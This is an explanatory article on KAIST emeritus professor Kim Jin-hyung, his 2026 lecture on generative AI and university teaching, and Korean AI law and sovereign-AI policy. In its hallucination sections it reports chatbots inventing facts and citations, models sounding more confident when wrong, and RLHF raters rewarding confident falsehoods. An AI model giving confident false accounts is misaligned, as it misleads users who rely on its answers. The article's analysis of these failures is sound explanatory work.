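# Kim Jin-hyung on generative AI and Korean AI policy

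## Who Kim Jin-hyung is and where he has set out his views

Kim Jin-hyung (김진형, born 27 March 1949) is a South Korean computer scientist and an emeritus professor at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. He was among the country's first AI researchers and later ran a state institute for software policy and an institute for AI research. In March 2026 he lectured at KAIST on generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, video or code) and on what universities should teach now that students can use it. His known remarks on Korean technology policy date from 2019 and 2022, before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on AI.

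### Career

Kim includes a short biography of himself in his KAIST lecture, *AGI시대의 도래, 대학교육의 역할을 다시 묻는다* ("The AGI era arrives: asking again about the role of university education", 2026), because he once gave it to a chatbot to see whether it could then write a better acrostic on his name.

According to the biography, he worked from 1973 as a software developer at KIST, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology. He earned his doctorate at UCLA under Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, a way for programs to reason with probabilities. After doing AI research at the Hughes laboratories in the United States, he joined KAIST in 1985 and ran its AI laboratory until 2014, training about 100 master's and doctoral students. His research interests were Bayesian networks, neural networks and pattern recognition.

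Kim also helped turn early Korean AI research towards processing the Korean language and its alphabet, Hangul. In 1985 he led the founding of an AI research group within the Korean information science society and became the group's first chair. He helped found a Pacific Rim conference on AI and organised its second meeting, in Seoul in 1992. In 2005 he chaired an international conference on document recognition, also in Seoul. KAIST's *연구센터 현황조사* (2026), a survey of research centres, independently lists him as the second head of the Center for AI Research, the university's first AI research organisation, which opened in 1990.

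He had therefore worked with probability, neural networks and the Korean language for decades before chatbots became popular. But he stopped running the laboratory in 2014, three years before Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The biography does not mention any involvement in building such a model.

### Software policy, 2014 to 2022

Kim was the first head of the Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRI), a state think tank. It opened in March 2014, according to *&lt;SW중심사회&gt; 100호 발간을 맞이하여*, later director Park Hyun-je's foreword to the hundredth issue of SPRI's magazine. Kim described the institute's origins in an interview with the magazine, *새로운 패러다임의 변화에 선제적으로 대응하길* ("Respond early to the change of paradigm"), probably for the same issue, which appeared in October 2022. By then he was president of Incheon Jaeneung University.

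The government was merging science, technology and communications into one ministry, and Kim saw a chance to argue that software needed dedicated long-term policy research. Officials disliked setting up new state-funded institutes, so SPRI began as an annex to an agency that carries out policy. Kim still regretted this in the interview. He added that after 2016 several state institutes competed for control of AI policy and SPRI lost standing.

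Kim's interest in policy grew out of his students' experiences. He had urged them to found software companies, and some left the industry in misery. Kim blamed piracy and public-sector buyers, who took the right to resell a program's source code along with the right to use it. Students who went into games and internet portals suffered less from both, and he was pleased to see firms such as Naver, Kakao and NC grow large.

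In the interview, he also objected to professors and officials who treat AI as distinct from software and build separate organisations for it. The same developers make both, he said, and a country that wants to be good at AI needs sound computing infrastructure first. A foreign institute had ranked South Korea fifth in the world in AI for 2021. Kim suspected the ranking was too high, though he admitted that it felt good.

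He had been blunter in April 2019, when he was director of AIRI, an AI research institute (인공지능연구원). In *인공지능 시대에 대응하는 소프트웨어정책연구소의 역할*, a set of slides on SPRI's role in the age of AI, Kim called South Korea a "kingdom of regulation" (규제 왕국). His evidence was that 40.9% of the world's hundred most heavily funded business models could not operate there. Kim does not explain the figure, but it presumably measures money invested, since a count of a hundred models would give a whole number. He put it beside Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" law, an attempt to hold back the motor car.

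In the same slides, Kim listed failed technology policies, including excessive protection of personal data, state intervention in programmers' pay, and dependence on official digital certificates and ActiveX, a Microsoft browser add-on. The lesson he drew was to follow global standards and adapt quickly. He counted compulsory software lessons in schools and a programme of "software-centred universities" as the greatest successes. He had pushed for both at SPRI, but in the later interview he conceded that the school lessons were not working properly.

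These views show impatience with regulation, but Kim was criticizing data rules, procurement and barriers to new businesses. His 2019 slides predate the AI Basic Act by more than five years, so they do not show what he thinks of it.

### Basic terms

Kim divides AI into two kinds in his 2026 lecture. Analytical AI classifies, predicts or judges from existing data, as when a program labels a photograph "cat". Generative AI makes something new, such as a drawing of a cat on request.

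A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build many services. Its developers first pre-train it on large amounts of data, then fine-tune it for particular tasks. Kim says pre-training requires a lot of computation and fine-tuning a lot of human labour. Compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, comes mostly from graphics chips (GPUs). A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact.

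An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with tools. Kim gives the example of an agent told to analyse a company's results and write a report. It searches the web, gathers data, reads the files and drafts the text on its own.

Kim's title refers to an era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He doesn't define the term himself. He sketches three stages of AI development: tools that carry out single commands, agents to which people delegate whole tasks, and finally the "companion". He places general intelligence only in the last stage, together with superintelligence and "the end of labour", and gives no date for that stage.

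Sovereign AI is a country's control over the models, data and computing it depends on, often gained by building its own models. ETRI, a state electronics research institute, compares national sovereign AI strategies in seven areas: data, models, computing infrastructure, services, governance, energy and capital. The AI Basic Act legally defines AI as high-impact when it is used where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights.

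### From AlphaGo to the AI Basic Act

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In *초거대·생성 AI의 국내외 현황과 이슈*, an overview of very large and generative models, Cho Young-im describes that match and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the two great shocks. The match showed that AI could beat a human in a contest, and ChatGPT showed that it could write and talk like a human.

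Korea was slow to legislate on AI. The government announced a national AI strategy in December 2019 and a roadmap for AI law a year later, according to *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스* (2024), a guide for companies by the law firm Hwawoo. Legislators began proposing AI bills in 2020. A 2022 bill for a basic act lapsed, and by October 2024 members of the next Assembly had introduced ten more. In the meantime, by Hwawoo's count, 23 existing laws and decrees governed AI in practice.

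On 12 November 2024 the science ministry named Kim Myung-joo, a specialist in AI ethics at Seoul Women's University, as the first director of a national AI safety institute, Asia Economy reported in *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. The Act merged 19 bills, five from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides jointly, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim. It became law on 21 January 2025. It took effect on 22 January 2026 and places duties on companies that offer high-impact, generative or high-performance AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026).

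Writers disagree on whether the Act was the first of its kind. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on AI and social security, calls it the world's second, while the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive national framework. Both can be right, because the earlier law is the European Union's, and the EU is not a single country. Yang adds that the Act combines the European emphasis on rights with the American one on industry, and leans towards the latter.

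Over the same period, the government began to fund Korean foundation models in the name of sovereign AI. Herald Business reported that by early 2026 Naver Cloud and NC AI were already out of the competition, which was still under way. Both belong to the internet and games companies whose growth had pleased Kim in 2022.

### The lecture of March 2026

Korean-language searches found only one text by Kim since 2023, the KAIST lecture, though he may well have written columns or given interviews that they missed. In the lecture, Kim says nothing about the AI Basic Act, sovereign AI, Korean-built models or GPU supply. The current language models he lists are American and Chinese.

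| Date | Text | Setting and audience | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Kim's slides on SPRI | Talk addressed to SPRI | What AI can do, national strategies, talent, regulation |
| Probably October 2022 | SPRI interview | SPRI's monthly magazine, for readers interested in software and policy | The Korean software industry, SPRI's founding, education |
| March 2026 | Kim's KAIST lecture | KAIST campus, university audience | Generative AI and the future of university teaching |

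The lecture survives as 68 slides without a transcript, so much of the argument appears as headlines. Kim covers the effects of generative AI on finance, medicine, science, programming and war, then spends nearly half of the slides on how it works, where it fails and how to use it. The last twelve slides are about the university. He credits Google's Gemini for a summary of hallucination tests and a conversation with the AI search service Perplexity for a slide on Google's data centres, so his figures need checking against the original studies.

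Kim sometimes overstates his evidence in headlines. In one, for example, he writes that OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook human experts in medical care in August 2025. The chart below it compares scores on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult clinical exam questions, and its human experts are "pre-licensed", meaning not yet licensed to practise. A high score is an achievement, but the test does not measure how patients fare.

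Kim argues that AI is weakening universities' 150-year-old system of certification. He says students copy essays, papers and code from chatbots and professors rely on AI for marking and feedback, so a degree certifies less than it did. He also claims that employers now hire for practical skills and that a portfolio of AI work is replacing the diploma, but he gives no hiring figures to support this.

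Kim expects fast calculation, memorising and following set procedures to become less valuable for students to learn. He expects more from people who can define a problem, work with AI, tolerate complexity, and make a judgement and answer for it. He argues that AI can lay out the options but cannot decide. That is hard to reconcile with his own slides, which describe agents that choose their own steps and AI that designs and executes military operations. His claim is more convincing as a view of who should bear responsibility for a decision than as a description of what the software can do.

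Kim wants professors to design questions rather than explain answers, and to grade how students reason through problems that have no model solution. One proposed exercise is about the urban heat island effect, the tendency of cities to be hotter than the land around them. Students use GPT to set out the causes and the main variables, such as ground temperature and the share of green space. They then build a simulation in MATLAB or PyTorch to predict how the heat spreads over time. Finally, they use GPT again to summarise the results and draft a policy proposal, perhaps for more parks in the city centre. The exercise combines generative and analytical AI, and Kim thinks students need both.

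He gives the American examples of the Wharton business school, which has made the use of AI compulsory and grades students on how well they design prompts and detect hallucinations, and William & Mary, where professors and student AI fellows redesign courses together as equals. KAIST's president, Bae Choong-sik, said in an interview on 1 December 2026 that the university would overhaul its curriculum from March 2027 and divide it into three levels according to how much AI each uses, as Park Hee-bum reported in *배충식 KAIST 총장 "커리큘럼 내년 3월 전면 개편…AI중심"* (2026).

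## How Kim explains language models and their errors

Kim describes a language model as a function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word. He traces both chatbots' abilities and their errors to this process, and concludes that people can reduce hallucination but never remove it.

### From words to sentences

Kim starts with the idea that a word gets its meaning from the words around it. In his example, "the ripe red AA on the tree is delicious", a reader can guess that AA is a fruit, probably an apple. A model reaches a similar result through training, which gives each word a vector, a long list of numbers that marks a position in a space. Words that occur in similar sentences end up close together.

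The model then takes the text so far, computes a probability for every candidate word, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Kim gives typical sizes of more than 100,000 tokens for the vocabulary and 128,000 tokens, or about 400 pages, for the context. He treats tokens as words, though many are only fragments of words. A longer context helps because the detail that determines the next word may be many pages back.

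The transformer computes these probabilities. Its input layer replaces each word with its vector and adds information about the word's position in the sentence, without which "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. A step called self-attention then calculates how relevant each word is to the others and mixes their vectors in those proportions. It does this for all the words in parallel, using several sets of proportions at once. A small network then refines each vector separately, and the transformer adds the step's input back to its output and rescales the sum. The steps from self-attention onward form a block, and the transformer stacks many of these blocks. The last layer produces one score for each item in the vocabulary.

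A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z is a word's score, its probability is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. Three candidate words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get about 67%, 24% and 9%. A program that picks at random according to these probabilities will usually write the first word and occasionally the third.

Kim uses this randomness to explain why ChatGPT gave him different answers to the same question in May 2023, February 2025 and February 2026. The explanation is correct in principle, but OpenAI changed its models over those three years, so the answers would probably have differed even without any random choice. Asking the same model the question twice would have been a better demonstration.

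### Fine-tuning on human answers

A model that predicts the next word is not necessarily a good conversation partner. Kim lists replies from an early GPT model: his leg has two eyes, the Earth is shaped like a delicious doughnut, and Queen Elizabeth was president of the United States in 1600. He compares such a model to a well-read intern who sometimes lies to please you.

Companies correct this with human labour. First, people write good answers to sample questions, and the model trains on them. Kim puts Meta's collection at 100,000 examples. Then the model writes its own answers and people rank them, a stage for which Kim gives Meta's figure as one million. The rankings train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards higher scores, a process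 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Kim describes the work as teaching by hand, stitch by stitch, and notes that OpenAI paid workers in Kenya two dollars an hour, in poor conditions. He presents RLHF mainly as a way to instil ethics and social values. But a reward model learns which answers raters prefer, and raters can prefer a confident answer that is false.

### Whether reasoning appears by itself

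According to Kim, reasoning appeared suddenly once the number of parameters and the amount of data passed a threshold. Parameters are the adjustable values that determine how a model's output depends on its input. He calls this sudden appearance emergence and likens it to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Nobody programs the new abilities or can easily predict when they will appear. His examples are solving mathematics problems that were not in the training data, writing code, translating without special training, and producing biased output.

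In his best example, Kim invented a function, abc, and told a chatbot that abc(12345) = 15. The chatbot replied that it could not explain the equation without more information. He added abc(34) = 7, abc(345) = 12, abc(3456) = 18 and abc(5678) = 26, then asked for abc(34567). The chatbot answered 25, which is correct if abc adds up the digits (3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7). It needed only the examples in the conversation, not retraining.

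He then tried a variation, bcd, with bcd(12345) = 14 and bcd(34) = 6. The chatbot worked out that the rule was the sum of the digits minus one, and gave 17 for bcd(3456). Its reply also said Kim had given bcd(345) = 11, which is not among the prompts on his slide. Either he shortened the conversation on the slide or the chatbot made up an example that fit the rule.

These are real inferences, though easy ones. Adding digits is a common exercise, so the rule probably wasn't new, even though the name abc was. All of Kim's inputs are also runs of consecutive digits, and a number such as 907 would have been a harder test. Another of his examples was less successful. He asked GPT-3.5 for a three-line acrostic on his name, got four lines with the wrong first syllables, and showed it a correct acrostic on the Korean word for ginger tea. The next attempt again had four lines, and their first syllables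 spelled neither that word nor his name. A chatbot produced a proper acrostic only in a later exchange, where Kim had supplied his biography.

Kim illustrates step-by-step reasoning with a problem about tennis balls. He told GPT-4 that he had two balls and had bought two more cans, and asked how many balls he had. GPT-4 answered eight, based on three balls per can. When Kim said that his cans held four, it corrected the total to ten. He writes that this reasoning ability usually appears in models with 100 billion parameters or more, but gives no source.

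Researchers disagree about how sudden such jumps are, partly because the choice of measure can create them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. Its chance of solving the whole problem is p¹⁰. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the share of solved problems goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A graph of solved problems would show a sharp rise from near zero, even though accuracy on each step improved gradually. This weakens the comparison with freezing water, though the new ability is just as useful.

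Kim's threshold of 100 billion has a similar weakness. An ETRI report on the race that followed GPT-3 in 2020 uses the same figure to define "hyperscale" language models. The report also lists bias, harmful output and inefficiency as problems that greater scale alone won't solve. Kim himself attributes reasoning to more than size. He says that asking a model to think in steps raises its scores, and that reinforcement learning teaches it to notice mistakes, break up hard steps and try another approach. If training matters that much, a much smaller model could learn to reason too. His threshold may then describe how companies built models in the early 2020s, and it is a poor guide to the minimum size today.

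Lee Deokhwan, a professor emeritus at Sogang University, denies that fluent text is a sign of intelligence. He agrees with the linguist Noam Chomsky that generative AI is high-tech plagiarism, and wants an AI that can tell truth from falsehood. Kim also says that chatbots cannot judge what is true. But plagiarism does not explain the results Kim cites from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. The systems received the problems and wrote their solutions in ordinary language. The contest sets new problems each year, so there were no published solutions to copy.

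### Why models invent facts

On 13 May 2023, Google's chatbot Bard described Kim as a pioneer of Korean AI who had taught many of the country's researchers. It also falsely stated that he had died in December 2022. Kim uses the reply to show how an invented fact can be hard to notice among true ones.

His other cases have more serious consequences. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal lawyer, passed on legal citations that AI had invented, and they reached a court. In a 2023 test of ChatGPT on medicine, 12 of 20 answers contained factual errors and 41 of 59 references were entirely fabricated, some with authors who did not exist. Kim warns that invented references spread when later papers copy them. He also cites a 2025 finding, which he credits to MIT, that models use 34% more confident language when they are wrong.

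Kim explains hallucination by the way models store knowledge. Training compresses a huge amount of text into a limited number of parameters, which preserve general patterns better than individual facts. The text also contains errors and gaps. A model has no separate component that checks statements against the world, and it must produce a next word at every step, so it tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with something plausible. Kim distinguishes answers that distort a document the user supplied from answers that make up outside facts. He also distinguishes mistakes inherited from wrong or outdated training data from mistakes in combining correct facts.

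ChatGPT's comparison of 3.9 and 3.11 belongs to the last kind. ChatGPT correctly rewrote 3.9 as 3.90 and compared 0.90 with 0.11, but then said 0.11 was larger. Kim asked for a short Python program to compare two numbers, and ChatGPT wrote a correct one. When he had it run the program, ChatGPT reported the result as 3.9, but repeated that 3.11 was really the larger number and suggested checking the code. It answered correctly when asked about 0.9 and 0.11 alone.

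Searches turned up no columns by Kim on ChatGPT from 2023 or 2024, but his lecture suggests what he thinks has changed. He pairs an arithmetic test from May 2023 with one from February 2026 and writes that the chatbot "used to" waver on simple sums, but he treats random variation and hallucination as permanent. He seems to think that developers could fix weak arithmetic but that invented facts result from the way the models are designed.

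Kim Seoung-bum (2025), a professor at Korea University, also considers hallucination natural in a model with limited training data. He compares the model to a professor asked about an unfamiliar subject. Some professors will say they don't know, while a vain one will piece together the most plausible answer he can. Kim Jin-hyung's "structural" explanation leaves out this difference. A model's knowledge will always be limited, but a developer can train it to decline more often instead of making up an answer.

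### The error rates of 2026

Kim credits the summary of four hallucination tests to Gemini. His source line also names Suprmind, which compiled the results, and one of the testers, Vectara. He may not have taken the numbers directly from the testers, so the table gives them as they appear in his lecture.

| Test | What it measures | Results according to Kim |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis | Correct answers, invented answers and refusals on 6,000 questions in 42 subjects | Invented answers: Claude 4.1 0%, Gemini 3 Pro 88% |
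| Vectara | Facts in a summary that are missing from the original, using 7,700 articles | About 10% in general, Gemini 3 Pro 13.6% |
| Google's FACTS | Accuracy with supplied documents, images, stored knowledge and web search | Gemini 3 Pro 68.8 points, GPT-5 61.8, Grok 4 53.6, Claude 4.1 46.5 |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Whether a cited news source matches the answer | Errors: Perplexity 37%, ChatGPT 67%, Gemini 76%, Grok-3 94% |

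The 88% for Gemini 3 Pro makes more sense as a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly than as a share of all its answers. If the model had invented 88% of all its answers, it could have got at most 12% right, yet Kim says it had the highest accuracy in the same test. On the first reading, a model that got half of the 6,000 questions right would have invented answers to 2,640 of the other 3,000 and declined to answer 360.

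On this reading, Claude's 0% would mean that it declined every question it could not answer, but would not show how many it could answer. An exact zero over thousands of questions looks doubtful, and Kim writes on the next slide that zero is impossible. A model can reach zero on such a test by refusing everything, so his claim holds only for a model that still gives useful answers. Claude 4.1 also has the lowest score in the Google test, where Gemini comes first. Whether Claude or Gemini is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

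Kim's notes on the Vectara test include a rate of 50 to 80% for knowledge questions. That range must come from another source, because the test evaluates summaries and does not ask such questions. He also reports that reasoning models do worse at summarising, because they try to offer insight and add things that are not in the original. All these rates are out of date, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the models in the table.

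### Four ways to reduce errors

Kim argues that users have to manage hallucination because it is part of the design of language models. His main remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a company database or an encyclopedia for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then draw on these documents and depends less on what its parameters store. Kim says this cuts hallucination by 73 to 86%. That is a relative reduction, so an error rate of 50% would fall to between 7 and 13.5%. He doesn't say which study produced the range, which models it covered or what the rate was beforehand, so it isn't safe to assume the same benefit elsewhere.

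In the news test in Kim's table, even the search service Perplexity got 37% of the citations wrong. A system can find the right page and still misreport it. Kim raises this problem by asking ChatGPT and Gemini what happens when a search result contradicts what a model has learned. ChatGPT replied that the learned probabilities carry more weight, while Gemini said developers design systems so that the search result prevails. Neither reply is good evidence, because chatbots can also be wrong about how they work.

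The second remedy is to have several models check one another's answers. Kim reasons that models with different training data are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. If two models were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But much of their training text comes from the same web pages, so they can make the same mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

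In staged verification, the model drafts, checks and revises its claims within a single answer. This can catch a slip, but the model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it checks as when it writes. It can also fail after a correct check, as in Kim's decimal example, where the check gave the right result but ChatGPT kept the wrong answer.

His last suggestion is to lower the temperature, a number by which the program divides all the scores before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% in the earlier example become about 87%, 12% and 2%. Close to zero, the program picks the top word almost every time. Answers become more cautious and repeatable, but they become more accurate only if the most probable word is also the true one. If the training data contain a common mistake, the program will reliably repeat it at a low temperature.

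All four remedies apply while the model is in use. Park and Lee (2024), in *Literature Review of AI Hallucination Research Since the Advent of ChatGPT*, surveyed 654 computer science papers from December 2022 to January 2024 and found that researchers also try to reduce the problem in training, through fine-tuning on good examples and RLHF. These are probably the best ways to teach a model to decline a question. Kim explains both methods at length but leaves them off his list, perhaps because his lecture is about using chatbots and an ordinary user can't apply them. He leaves it to the user to judge whether an answer is true.

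### The cost of one more answer

By Kim's figures, COIN, a system that JPMorgan introduced in 2017 to read loan contracts, replaced 360,000 hours of expert work. In discussing it, he writes that training a model and building the servers costs money, but that processing more after that adds no cost. Near the end of the lecture he again puts the marginal cost of knowledge, the cost of one more unit, at zero.

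Kim's own description of the transformer shows that extra use costs money. The network has to do another round of calculation for each new word, which takes chips and electricity. A long answer therefore costs more than a short one, and an agent that searches, reads and drafts a report costs even more. His remedies for hallucination, which include checking an answer with two more models, add to the cost. Kim also describes how Google used AI to cut the energy for cooling its data centres by 40%, partly by predicting demand from the load on the servers. The load helps predict demand because heavier use requires more cooling, which adds to the cost as well.

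Korean researchers treat the cost of running language models as a serious problem. *EE Professor Kim Joo-Young Developed A ChatGPT Core AI Semiconductor*, an announcement from KAIST's electrical engineers, refers to the "astronomical computing costs" of operating large language models and presents a chip with 2.4 times the price efficiency. In a January 2026 report, Lee Seung-min of ETRI said the AI industry was shifting from competing over the scale of training to competing over running models. He discussed at length how to reduce the computation and memory needed to run them.

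Kim would have been right to say that one more answer costs very little compared with an hour of a lawyer's time, and it may cost a customer on a flat subscription nothing. But a company or government that serves millions of people has to pay for every answer and needs enough chips and electricity to produce them.

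## Korean models, computing power and talent

Kim's only known statement on how Korea should compete in large language models dates from February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. He told the Korea JoongAng Daily that the quantity of data matters most for very large models. He therefore advised developing services quickly with open source code and models, which anyone can download and adapt, and becoming "part of the ecosystem", according to *As AI war rages, Korea seeks a place among giants* on Daum News.

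His premise could also support the opposite advice. In 2021 Naver became the third company to present its own large language model, after OpenAI and Huawei. Naver said it trained the model on 6,500 times as much Korean text as OpenAI used for GPT-3. If data matters most, a company with that much Korean text has a good reason to build its own model. In the same article, Zhang Byoung-tak, director of Seoul National University's AI institute, saw Naver's and Kakao's data as a strength. Kim's advice better suits a start-up such as Scatter Lab, which was building a chatbot on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model.

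Kim says in his 2026 lecture that the quality of a foundation model strongly affects every service built on it, and that such models form ecosystems that considerably influence their users. That could be an argument for a Korean model, but he doesn't apply it to Korea. He also describes how the US government barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kim treats this as a conflict between ethics and security, and doesn't discuss what it means for countries that rely on American models.

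Searches found no statement by Kim on sovereign AI, the GPU shortage or researchers leaving the country. His 2023 advice is closest to the view that Korea should specialise and use foreign technology for the rest. But it isn't enough to place him in the present dispute, because he gave it before the government started its sovereign AI programme and was talking about how to launch services quickly.

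### The case for a Korean model

While in Ulsan for the launch of an AI data centre project in June 2025, President Lee Jae-myung compared opponents of sovereign AI to people who say Korea need not farm because Vietnam has plenty of cheap rice (Financial News, *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?*, 2025). According to Herald Business, the government wants a global alternative to American and Chinese foundation models, and wants to keep data that affect national security in the country. A Korean model would also give Korea bargaining power, since a buyer with an alternative can refuse a supplier's price or conditions.

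A year later, supporters of this view gained an example. Im Jin (2026), a senior fellow at a Korean finance research institute, writes in *What are the minimum requirements for sovereign AI?* that the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's best models, including Fable 5, in June 2026, and that the company suspended the services at once. The controls did not last long, but users abroad lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in.

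Lee's comparison works well for services that a foreign company runs on its own machines, but less well for models in general. A company that has downloaded an open model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, can keep using it on Korean machines whatever the developer's government decides. Kim's 2023 advice would therefore have offered some protection against a cut-off like the one in June 2026, at least until the downloaded model became outdated. Even a Korean-built model needs imported chips. The chips already in Korea would keep working during an embargo, but the country could not add to them or replace them.

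### Controlling only what matters most

Im considers Korean models an important part of sovereign AI but not the whole of it. He sets three minimum conditions:

- Korea can keep its essential AI functions going for a certain period if a foreign government or company cuts off supply.
- Korean law governs the data and the ethical and legal responsibility for the models.
- Operators can run the systems without foreign technical support and switch to another model or other infrastructure.

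A foreign model can meet all three if it runs in a Korean data centre and the operator has a replacement ready. A Korean model on a foreign cloud service could fail the first. Im would insist on domestic control in defence, finance and public administration, but use the best global technology in most commercial work. He warns that forcing companies to use weaker Korean models would hold back their productivity.

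Others share Kim Jin-hyung's preference for choosing which areas of AI to focus on. Kim Yooseok, head of the Choi Jong-hyun Academy, calls AI sovereignty a strategic decision about which areas the nation must control and where it can cooperate, Digital Today reported. Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition People Power Party lawmaker, said in The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026) that the government's strategy needed "selection and concentration". He also pointed out that large data centres need stable power.

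In a report, a KAIST team led by Park Kyung Ryul proposes that countries other than the two AI superpowers cooperate. Co-author Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, expects these countries to face "insurmountable barriers" soon if each tries to develop frontier AI alone (KAIST, 2026). Sharing the cost would make a strong model more affordable. But Korea would depend on its partners for new versions, and the partners would have to agree in advance on who could restrict access.

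Heesoo Jang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst is more sceptical of the whole idea, arguing in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency* that governments and companies speak of autonomy while still working within infrastructure that the United States dominates. This criticism applies to Korea's purchases of American chips, but some forms of dependence are riskier than others. A government with machines in its own country has months to respond to an embargo, while the users of a remote service may have no time.

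The two camps therefore disagree more about cost than about control. If a Korean team can get close to the best foreign models at a reasonable price, Im's warning about productivity is much weaker. If the team falls far behind, companies will use the foreign models anyway unless the government stops them.

### The foundation-model competition

The government is holding a competition to develop a Korean AI model. Its ministry and agencies want the model to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading global ones, according to American Ceramic Society Bulletin's *AI with national nuances*. The selected companies are to receive more than 200 billion won (about US$140 million) in public money. This covers costs including data, GPU rental and staff, according to Herald Business.

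If a GPU costs 50 million won, the whole sum would buy 4,000 of them and leave nothing for data or salaries. That may be enough for a good model, but it is a small budget for catching up with the largest companies in the world.

The 95% target is also harder to meet than it looks, because it rises whenever a foreign company releases a better model. If the leader's score on a test rises from 80 to 90, a Korean model's score has to rise from 76 to 85.5 to stay on target. On easy tests, a model can meet the target and still be much less reliable than the leader. If the leader answers 98% of the questions correctly, a Korean model meets the target with about 93%, which means about 7 mistakes in a hundred answers against the leader's 2.

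A contest for independent models may exclude a strong model that relies on foreign parts, so the early elimination of Naver Cloud and NC AI does not prove that their models were poor. Searches did not turn up the results of later rounds. Officials were confident at the start of the year. In AJP's *Korea confident in AI sovereignty* (2026), Lim Moon-young, vice chair of the national AI strategy committee, said the debate had moved from whether sovereign AI was possible to "we can do it".

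### From two servers to 260,000 GPUs

In early 2025, KAIST had two servers for its national projects with Nvidia's H100, then the essential GPU for advanced research. Researchers at Korea University joined waiting lists, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Has Only Two H100 Servers for National Projects*. Such a server usually holds eight GPUs, so KAIST would have had about sixteen.

In early 2025 the government planned to provide 18,000 GPUs for a national computing centre and about 1 trillion won for talent and basic technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Establishing 'AI Sovereignty' Should Take Priority Over Developing Korean-Style AI*. Korea later reached an agreement with Nvidia for 260,000 of the company's newest GPUs. Kim Ki-eung calls the agreement a statement of intent in *South Korea's 260,000 GPUs and vision for AI hub*. In November 2025 Lee Hong-joo, a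 management professor at the Catholic University of Korea, wrote in SPRI's magazine that Korea was quickly making up its shortage of AI infrastructure. The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 lists computing infrastructure first among its twelve areas, ahead of new technology, talent and models.

At 700 watts each, the maximum for an H200 (the H100's successor), the 260,000 GPUs would draw 182 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. The newer generation of GPUs needs more power.

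Even when a country has many GPUs in total, a doctoral student may not be able to get one. Digital Today reports that the government leases capacity in three companies' data centres and gives universities and research institutes virtual shares of it. Each project may use its share for at most twelve months, and companies pay 5 to 10% of the market price. This is much better than a waiting list, but a doctorate takes several years, and a laboratory that loses its allocation after twelve months will find it hard to plan long experiments.

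The government has also begun to support Korean alternatives to imported chips. KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), an issue of an economic policy magazine, describes a package that links Korean AI chips with foundation models, cloud infrastructure and services, and supports the whole process up to running AI in data centres. If the package succeeds, it would reduce Korea's dependence on imported chips, something a Korean model alone cannot do.

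### The people who build the models

Korea had the fifth-highest outflow of AI talent among 36 OECD countries in early 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported, and companies named the talent shortage as their biggest challenge. A ranking does not show how many researchers left, how senior they were or how many will return. Kim himself would have counted as a loss when he left for the United States, but he came back to teach at KAIST.

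Lee Hong-joo writes that however many chips a country buys, people still have to develop and run the models. In July 2025, Kyung Nakyung, a computer science professor, wrote that policy should produce free competition among companies and countless people who can "stand on the shoulders of giants". This is close to Kim's 2023 advice to start from what others have published.

Universities were struggling to train AI talent. Even Seoul National University, which had long capped its student numbers, was adding 21 places in computer engineering, but facilities, equipment and teachers were in short supply, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Building Infrastructure Comes First for Becoming a Top 3 AI Power*. A shortage of GPUs is probably easier to fix than a shortage of professors, because a government can buy GPUs within a year or two, while professors take much longer to train.

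In the 2022 interview with SPRI's magazine, Kim said he had devoted himself to training people and to policy because he believed Korea could be good at software, though he admitted that the evidence for this was thin. In his 2026 lecture, he is more concerned with what every student should be able to do than with the number of AI specialists.

### What Kim wants students to learn

Kim wants students to learn to define problems, take responsibility for decisions, filter out a model's errors and biases, and keep to their own values when AI suggests something else. He compares the student to a conductor.

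In science and engineering, Kim would replace much of the lecturing with team projects on real data, often with companies or research institutes. Participation, discussion, reflection and finished work would count for more than exam results. He wants assignments to test whether students can explain their reasoning, not just whether their program runs. Students would also learn to question a chatbot, for example by asking it for sources or another point of view.

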